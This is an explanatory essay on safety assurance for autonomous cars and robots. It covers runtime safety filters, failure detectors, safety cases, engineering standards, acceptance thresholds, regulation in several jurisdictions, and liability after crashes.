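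Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that software can check than about how to drive. This makes it well suited to enforcing limits at run time. A new driving model may propose very different paths from the old one, but the same formula can reject those that leave too small a gap.

Choosing the numbers is the difficult part. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the safe gap is 30.7 metres, and a car following at 27.8 metres could hit it at about 17 km/h. Assuming the front car could stop instantly would raise the gap to 41.9 metres, which would make the car extremely cautious and disrupt traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values because they determine how much carelessness from others a car has to allow for.

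### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Switching to a backup controller can be more drastic than necessary. A robot arm moving towards a person a little too quickly may only need to slow down. A control barrier function lets software make such small corrections. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) developed the method with cars in mind.

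Let x be the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The safe set is all states where h(x) ≥ 0. For an arm that must stay at least half a metre from a person, h could be the distance between them minus 0.5 metres.

The software then limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h can fall quickly, but it cannot fall at the boundary, where it is zero, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. A larger α lets the machine approach the boundary faster before the software intervenes.

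To apply this rule, the software needs a model of how the machine moves. A common form is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes the motion that happens without a command, u is the command and g describes the command's effect. If the main model proposes u₀, the filter chooses the command u that

minimises ‖u − u₀‖²

while satisfying ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −αh(x)

The symbol ∇h(x) stands for how h changes with each part of the state. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the same formulation. The filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep the machine within the limit, so it leaves a safe command unchanged.

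For the robot arm, suppose α is 2 per second and the person stands still. At 1.5 metres, h is 1, so the arm may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.75 metres, h is 0.25 and the limit is 0.5 metres per second. If the main model proposes 1 metre per second, the filter halves the speed. At 0.5 metres, h is 0, so the arm can't move any closer.

A filter can keep a machine safe by this definition and still stop it from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filtered machine can settle in the wrong place, repeat the same loop or drift away without limit. A robot arm reaching for a cup directly behind someone might stop in front of them and stay there. A robotaxi that got stuck like this could also block an ambulance.

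### What the proofs assume

RSS and control barrier functions both need accurate information about the surroundings. If the car in front is moving at 12 metres per second but the software measures 15, the safe gap in the earlier example is 32.9 metres, about 5 metres more than the software calculates. If the software doesn't detect the car, it has no gap to check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from their proof, and recommend at least two independent systems for detecting every object.

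The model of motion also has to be right. At 0.75 metres, the filter lets the arm approach at 0.5 metres per second because it assumes the person is standing still. If the person is walking towards the arm at 1 metre per second, the arm should instead be backing away at 0.5 metres per second. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) allows for unexpected pushes and modelling errors up to a stated size, but a stronger push could break the guarantee. The paper also offers a faster, learned approximation of the filter, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover it.

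Finally, a safe action has to exist. If the person lunges at 3 metres per second, the arm would have to retreat at 2.5. If the arm can move at only 1 metre per second, no command satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies in advance where such conflicts between safety and a machine's physical limits can arise, but only for machines with fairly simple equations of motion. No filter can help if the machine is already outside the safe set when the danger appears, as when a child runs out from behind a van too close for the car to stop.

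### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Engineers can write a formula for following distance, but not for every way a robot might fail to fold a shirt. Another approach is to watch for signs that a model can't handle a situation, then stop it or call a person.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a system that looks for two such signs. To detect an unfamiliar view, it compares a neural network with fixed random parameters to a second network trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on images from successful runs. The two networks give similar outputs for familiar images and different outputs for unfamiliar ones. To detect indecision, FIPER has the robot's model generate many possible action sequences for the same view and measures how scattered they are. It raises an alarm only if both signs persist over a short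 period, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar object and may briefly hesitate even when things are going well.

The alarm also needs a threshold, which conformal prediction can set using past runs. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest warning score in each of n successful runs and sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

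where δ is the acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a δ of 10%, it is the 90th score. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 10% chance of setting off the alarm. The method doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed, which is its great attraction. But the calibration includes no failures, so it can't guarantee how many of them the alarm will catch.

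Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two with real robots, including folding a rope into a pretzel. They compared three ways of setting the thresholds:

| Threshold | Formal limit on false alarms | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies over time, simple version | No | 91% | 35% |
| Varies over time, conformal band | Yes | 72% | 16% |
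| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% |

The thresholds with a formal limit raised fewer false alarms but missed many more failures. Their false alarm rates still exceeded the 1% to 10% the researchers had set. A likely reason is that many tests deliberately used changed objects or starting positions, while the guarantee covers only familiar conditions. The team also used the same runs for training and calibration, which, strictly speaking, the proof doesn't allow.

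False alarms become a bigger problem as robots improve. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time, like the one in the Mercedes-Benz trial, would fail about 40 times in 1,000 tasks. At the rates in the table's first row, the detector would catch about 36 of these failures and raise 336 false alarms, so nine out of ten alarms would be false. Researchers often test detectors on much less reliable robots. The three models in *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, succeeded in 81%, 61% and 54% of their runs.

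The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which its developers tested on six real-world tasks, raises an alarm if either of two warning scores is too high. This rule is sensible when a missed failure could hurt someone, but it can cause many false alarms. When Römer and colleagues tried it with their own scores, they caught at least 93% of failures but wrongly flagged at least 57% of successful runs.

### When conditions change

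Detectors are most useful in unfamiliar conditions, where their thresholds are also least reliable. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using *SAFE* (2025), a detector that estimates the risk of failure from a VLA's internal activity. They added runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data, then tested it under larger changes.

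On a real robot running π0, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A detector that always predicted failure would still have scored higher, at 0.73, because the robot failed more than half the time. With a related model, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. The detector's scores are averages over nine sensitivity settings, so a well-chosen setting could do better. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in arbitrary ways.

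The machine's own behavior can also change the conditions. Cars can use conformal prediction to draw a region around each predicted position of another road user and keep out of it. If this makes a car leave wider gaps, other drivers may start cutting into them, which they didn't do in the data used for calibration. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes this effect and responds by repeatedly collecting new data and recalibrating. *When Environments Shift* (2026) adjusts the regions to allow for a difference between the calibration data and real conditions. In a simulator, the adjusted regions contained the true paths as often as intended, but a developer still has to judge how large a difference to allow for.

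Even when conditions stay the same, the guarantee is an average over situations. Imagine a car whose predicted regions contain the pedestrian's true position 95% of the time. If 95% of the pedestrians are adults and 5% are children, the regions could be right for 99% of the adults and only 19% of the children:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95

The guarantee would still hold even if the car mispredicted four out of five children. Engineers could calibrate separately for children if they had enough data and the car recognised children reliably. They would then face the same problem with children on scooters, and with children on scooters in the rain. In an open environment, nobody can list all the groups that need their own guarantee, and the rarest groups have the least data.

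### Where can the machine go when it has to stop?

An alarm is useful only if there is a safe response to it. That depends on the machine's fallback state.

| Machine | If it loses all power | Usual fallback state | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | It rolls on without control | Stopped, preferably off the road | Brakes, steering and enough sensing to find a place |
| Multirotor drone | It falls | Landed, or descending by parachute | Motors and battery, or the parachute |
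| Humanoid robot | It may topple over | Sitting or crouching before the power goes off | Joint motors and balance control |
| Electricity grid | Customers lose their supply | Running under simpler controls | Generation, power lines and a backup controller |

A car has the easiest fallback of the four, which is to stop, but stopping in a fast lane or on a railway crossing can be more dangerous than driving on. Pulling over can also cause harm, as when Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

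A drone has to plan for its fallback much earlier. If the nearest safe landing place is 2 kilometres away and the drone flies at 15 metres per second, it needs enough battery for more than two minutes of flight, plus the landing. Below that charge, its state is no longer recoverable, even if it is still flying normally.

Cutting the power and applying the brakes is usually a good response to a fault in an industrial robot arm bolted to the floor. On a humanoid robot, the same emergency stop could cause an accident by making the robot fall. If a 1.7-metre robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. The robot therefore needs working motors to reach a safe position, even when the fault is in the software that controls them.

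A power grid has to keep running, so its fallback is another controller that can take over immediately. Operators may also cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. This can stop a cascading failure, but it causes a harm they are trying to avoid.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a very simple fallback that works at high speed. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, uses a preset manoeuvre in which it rolls the aircraft and pulls up. This works partly because the sky above is usually empty, whereas a car on a busy street has no direction that is nearly always clear.

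### Limits that depend on meaning

Most run-time checks limit quantities that software can calculate from measurements, such as distance, speed and force. They therefore miss the dangers that semantic safety covers, such as a robot gently handing a toddler a knife. A check for free space would also let a car drive past Waymo's burning vehicle.

Control barrier functions could handle some of these dangers if engineers could choose the right h. To keep a soft toy off a hot stove, h could be the distance between any flammable object and any hot surface, minus 30 centimetres. The filter would then keep the toy away from the stove, but only if the software correctly identified the toy as flammable and the stove as hot. It would probably rely on a general-purpose model for this, and such models often misjudged physical danger in the ASIMOV tests. If the model mistakes one hot stove in 50 for a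 cold one, the filter will let the toy get too close to that stove, even though the filter itself works as proved.

A separate model could check the first model's decisions, which would help as long as the two didn't make the same mistakes. Engineers can also set cruder limits that require little understanding of the situation. For example, preventing a robot from opening the knife drawer stops it from giving a toddler a knife from the drawer, but also from using those knives to chop vegetables. If a model could reliably tell a toddler from a cook, the limit could be narrower, but the child's safety would then depend on the model being right.

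## Who decides that a system is safe enough, and on what argument?

Crash records, simulations and run-time limits each cover part of the risk, and someone has to judge whether they are enough together. In most of the United States, the developer decides first and regulators can step in later. Elsewhere, an authority often must approve the vehicle before it carries anyone. Either way, the judgement increasingly rests on a safety case, a structured argument that sets out the evidence.

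### One claim about road works

Take a small part of a safety case for an invented robotaxi. The claim is that the car handles road works acceptably on the streets and freeways where it operates. The developer first has to define "acceptably", for example as entering no more than 1 in 10,000 of the closed lanes it comes to. It can then divide the claim into smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A reason for doubt |
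|---|---|---|
| The company's map lists most closures, and cars avoid them | A comparison of the map with what cars saw on the road | Crews start early or move the cones |
| The car recognises the other closures in time | Tests on recorded and simulated closures | The simulator rarely produces unusual layouts |
| The car then stays out, whatever else is happening | Tests that add debris or a fast car behind | No test includes police directing traffic |
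| A car that enters anyway stops clear of workers | Trials on a closed course, and response times of remote staff | Several cars enter at once and staff can't keep up |

Suppose the map lists 90% of closures, and the car misses 1 in 1,000 in testing. Multiplying the two gives

0.1 × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000

which just meets the target. But the closures missing from the map are mostly emergencies, where crews put out whatever cones they have. If the car misses 1 in 100 of those, it will enter 1 in 1,000 of all closures, ten times the target. The argument therefore needs another sub-claim, that the test closures resemble the unmapped ones. It also needs plenty of data, because it takes about 3,000 unmapped closures without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

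Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn part of the argument a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the support for it. If three of the cars drove into an active closure, that would rebut the claim that they recognise closures and stay out. If the developer discovered that the simulator never spaced its cones widely, that would undercut the claim, since the cars might still cope with wide gaps. The developer would then have to find better evidence, fix the car or narrow the claim, perhaps to city streets. California's freeway order forced Waymo to narrow its claim.

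### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, and operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. The case must show that each criterion Waymo uses is reasonable and give credible evidence that the cars meet it. Waymo's template has columns for the limits of the evidence and for counterarguments.

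*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for releasing a new version of a self-driving system. One compares predicted collision rates with a human benchmark at each level of severity. Another compares the car with a model of an attentive driver in conflicts that another road user starts. Others cover traffic law, cybersecurity, pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop improperly or get stranded. Waymo repeats the review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

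The specialists responsible for each method report on the release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can limit the number of miles, choose which cities get the release and set how quickly it reaches the fleet. No single criterion outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one number, so the board must use its judgement to weigh the twelve results.

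The paper gives no target values, so outsiders will find it hard to assess the judgement that a system is safe enough. For example, Waymo had a criterion for stranded cars months before the San Francisco power failure, but it is unclear whether the target allowed for a blackout.

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety-case programme. The auditors read its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and an ISO standard for safety cases. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows a serious procedure, but it doesn't establish that the procedure reaches the right answers. That same month, Waymo was installing a fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses, and the cars continued to do so even though the fix had passed Waymo's validation.

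### Do safety cases just confirm what developers want?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather engineers look for ways it could be unsafe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise calls writing a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning".

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

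Supporters reply that a good safety case includes the search for its own flaws. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that developers look for defeaters, argue the opposite side and record how they resolved each doubt. Waymo's column for counterarguments serves a similar purpose. These practices are an improvement, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out that finding defeaters takes a lot of work and relies on analysts who may be biased. An employee who wants the launch to go ahead can fill the column with weak objections. Reviewers with full access to the evidence and no stake in the launch would be a better safeguard.

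Another criticism is that developers can choose a weak definition of safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that UL 4600, the main US standard for safety cases, lets whoever writes the case define what "safe" means. A sound argument could then show that a car meets a poor standard. Regulators can fix this by setting the top-level claim themselves and leaving developers to argue that their vehicles satisfy it.

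### What the standards cover

Several standards divide up the work. The last column applies each of them to road works:

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A camera fails as the car approaches the cones |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | The camera works, but the car misreads the cones |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | The argument covers the car, map, remote staff and updates together |
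| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The training data include closures at night and in rain |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Robots that have to balance actively | A humanoid carrying cones loses its balance near a worker |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could avert it. Higher ratings require a stricter development process. Koopman and Widen point out that the third factor makes little sense if nobody is in the driver's seat. The standard also assumes that a car is safe if it works as its designers intended, so it doesn't cover a car that misreads traffic cones without malfunctioning.

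Under ISO 21448, developers look for situations in which a working system is dangerous, either because nobody specified the right behaviour or because the sensors or software aren't good enough. They continue until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen object that there may be too many rare hazards to find before launch. UL 4600 makes more allowance for this by requiring developers to monitor safety indicators after launch and keep correcting the system.

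ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the first two standards to machine learning. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, justify their choice of training and test data, and keep checking the component in use. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

Safety assurance for robots is further behind. Eide and Holt list current standards for industrial and personal-care robots, which cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops. In September 2026, the standard for robots that balance actively was still a committee draft. None of these standards includes a test of whether a robot recognises that it should refuse an instruction, such as a care-home resident's request for insulin.

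US law doesn't require a developer to follow any of them.

### Why learned models don't fit the older methods

Traditionally, engineers write a requirement, break it into smaller ones, write code for each and test the result. An inspector can start with the requirement "do not cross a line of cones" and find the code that implements it. A learned driving model contains no such code, because its behaviour comes from billions of parameters. Training examples define much of the behaviour that written requirements used to define.

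Koopman and Widen give the example of a model whose training data contain too few people in yellow clothing. The model might not recognise a road worker in yellow, or even recognise the worker as a person. An inspector who checked the requirements and the code would find no mistake in either, because the problem is in the training data. Developers can still set requirements for the whole car and test whether it meets them, but the tests cover only a sample of the situations it will encounter.

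Changing the model makes it harder to argue that the system is safe. If engineers rewrite one module of a traditional system, they can retest that module and the parts that depend on it, but retraining a large model can change its behaviour anywhere. If the old and new versions each pass 99.9% of 50,000 tests, each fails 50, and the new version could fail as many as 50 tests that the old one passed. Favarò and colleagues allow evidence from older versions to count only where it remains relevant to how the new one behaves.

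*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) presents Waymo's continuous assessment as one answer to the question of how to assess a system that keeps being updated. UN Regulation 156, now in force, requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved and, if so, to have the approval extended. In the United States, a company can replace its driving model without asking the federal government first.

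Eide and Holt propose permissions for robots that lapse if performance falls. Each would cover one robot, one type of task and one site. In their example for a care institution, the robot must work for at least 400 supervised hours and need no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or at most one in 400 hours. This test is weak because a robot that needed help twice as often as allowed would average two interventions in 400 hours and still have a 41% chance of passing. Eide and Holt acknowledge that the numbers lack empirical validation. Tying permission to a particular place is more convincing, because a good record in a warehouse is little evidence of how a robot will perform in a home with a toddler.

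### Better than whom?

Engineers call the most common threshold positive risk balance, which means that the automated car is safer than human drivers are. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually apply it to deaths, although a fuller comparison would include injuries. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies it to each level of injury separately:

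k × λ_system < λ_human

Here λ is the rate of injuries at that level, and k is a factor that makes the test stricter when it is above 1. With k = 2, the car has to be more than twice as safe. Each level is tested separately, so fewer bruises can't make up for more deaths. The framework leaves out collisions that other people cause and the system can't prevent. This is fair only if the human rate leaves them out too.

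A French rule called GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones (*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, 2025). If regulators treated the previous year's robotaxi as the existing system, the required standard would rise with each version.

The new UN rules set a stricter standard, requiring a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The crash rate of careful drivers is unknown, so authorities will mostly have to apply this standard to particular situations by asking what such a driver would have done.

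"Absence of unreasonable risk" is the usual safety threshold in standards and law. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable, but it sets no numerical limit. In practice, applying the threshold often means comparing the system with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU's rules and an earlier UN regulation both use the threshold and take human driving as the baseline.

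The last threshold is that no group should be worse off. Imagine that human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians in a city, and that automated cars would kill 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrians, who didn't choose to ride in the cars, would be twice as likely to die. Many people would reject that trade, and I think they would be right.

The test is hard to apply to many groups at once, though. If a regulator checked 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of looking worse off by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

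### Koopman's case against the average

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen accept that low overall risk matters, but argue that it can't be the only test, because a good average doesn't excuse a negligent act. Even if a study found that rolling through stop signs at empty junctions reduced rear-end crashes, a car programmed to do so would still be breaking the law, and its maker could be liable if it hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected. One manufacturer had to recall cars programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

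Averages also leave out harm that isn't a crash. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with many emergency calls. Two years before Waymo's freeway recalls, Koopman and Widen's examples included a robotaxi missing signs that reserved a clear-looking lane for construction vehicles.

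Koopman and Widen therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which is low overall risk. Other constraints could forbid shifting risk onto pedestrians or blocking fire engines. US regulators already work partly this way. NHTSA looks for patterns of dangerous behaviour, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically excused such patterns on the grounds that a vehicle was safer overall.

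Deciding which constraints to include is difficult. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that some could reduce the benefits of automation, or even make roads less safe, and a long enough list would keep every robotaxi off the road. The easiest constraints to defend are those that already apply to human drivers, such as staying out of closed lanes.

### What does delay cost?

If automated cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay results in deaths they would have prevented. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls a version of this argument perhaps the strongest objection to delaying deployment over ethical concerns. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over several decades.

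About 40,000 people a year die on US roads. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving at half the human death rate, a one-year delay would cost

40,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2,000 lives

Today's fleets are far smaller. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, over which human drivers would be involved in about two deaths at the national rate. If people drove those miles instead, pausing the whole fleet for a year would lead to at most about two more deaths, plus about 630 more injury crashes if Waymo's reported reduction is right. Those injuries are serious, but a restriction on freeways alone would give up only part of the benefit. The harm would be greater if caution now delayed the industry's growth for years.

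*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* replied in 2020 that the safety benefits were still speculative. Given Waymo's injury record, that reply no longer holds for its cars on city streets, but it still holds for freeways and for companies that publish no comparable record. The paper's other reply, that unacceptable behaviour could make the public lose trust in the technology, is stronger since Cruise closed.

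### Who has to approve what?

| Place | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle, and NHTSA can order a recall | In force; rules on driving behaviour still in development |
| California | The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission issue permits | In force |
| United Kingdom | The government authorises vehicles under the 2024 Act | Enacted; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
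| UN Regulation 185 | National authorities approve vehicle types | Not in force; late January 2027 at the earliest |
| European Union | National authorities approve vehicle types under EU rules | In force since 2022 |
| China | National pilot schemes and city permits | In force |
| US drones beyond the operator's sight | The FAA grants waivers, exemptions and certificates | In use; the FAA proposed a general rule in August 2025 |

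US federal standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes and lights. A company can put a driving computer in an ordinary car without any federal test of how well the computer drives. Zoox needed an exemption because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and in July 2026 it received the first one for a commercial driverless car (Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026)). The Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles (Popa (2026), *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The administration was also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July.

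California requires more, with approvals from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operating domain, and the Public Utilities Commission then approves a passenger safety plan before a company can carry paying riders there without a driver. In November 2025, the DMV let Waymo expand to areas including San Diego and Sacramento and use a new vehicle. Waymo then had to submit an updated plan to the commission, which had taken 54 days to approve an earlier update (CPUC (2025)).

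The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a named company responsible for how each one drives. The government decided to allow pilot driverless passenger services before the full scheme is ready.

The UN regulation comes closest to basing approval on the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs records that its drafters chose to rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their simulations are credible, record safety data and report on performance after launch. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

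The regulation will take effect only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's members object during a six-month period that began on 30 July (United Nations (2026)). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) was therefore too early when it reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month. The United States and China don't belong to the treaty. They take part in a parallel agreement, and each country has to adopt that agreement's version of the rules through its own regulatory process (Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

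The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They require manufacturers to demonstrate safe design and operation to a national authority, and originally limited approvals to small production runs. For robots, a new EU machinery regulation will apply from January 2027 and will require outside assessment of some safety functions that rely on machine learning.

China combines central and local control. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 car models for use on specified roads. Cities license robotaxi services, but the central government can intervene, as it did when it stopped issuing new licences after the Wuhan outage.

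US drone operators normally have to keep the aircraft in sight. Delivery companies get individual permission to fly farther, and need an air carrier certificate to carry other people's goods for payment. The FAA's proposed rule, Part 108, would replace much of this case-by-case approval with general requirements.

### Who pays after a crash?

Approval doesn't determine who is liable. In the United States, meeting federal vehicle standards doesn't protect a manufacturer from a lawsuit. An injured person usually has to prove that someone was negligent or that the product was defective, and the rules differ between states.

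The best-known decided case involved driver assistance. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so the company's total was

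0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla said it would appeal. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and exaggerated what it could do. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can owe damages even when the driver was plainly careless and legally in charge.

A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, so a claim after a crash is more likely to be made against the company that built or operates the car. Proving a defect could be difficult if nobody can identify the part of a learned model that caused the crash. Courts could avoid this problem by asking whether a person who drove the same way would have been negligent, which would usually be easy to answer if the car hit a road worker in a closed lane.

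Other countries have tried to make compensation simpler. Under a 2018 UK law, the insurer of a listed self-driving vehicle pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act will also protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls on regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear as the UN rules take effect.

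The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect, a court can presume one, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer then has to disprove it. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so two cars of the same model sold a few weeks apart could come under different rules.
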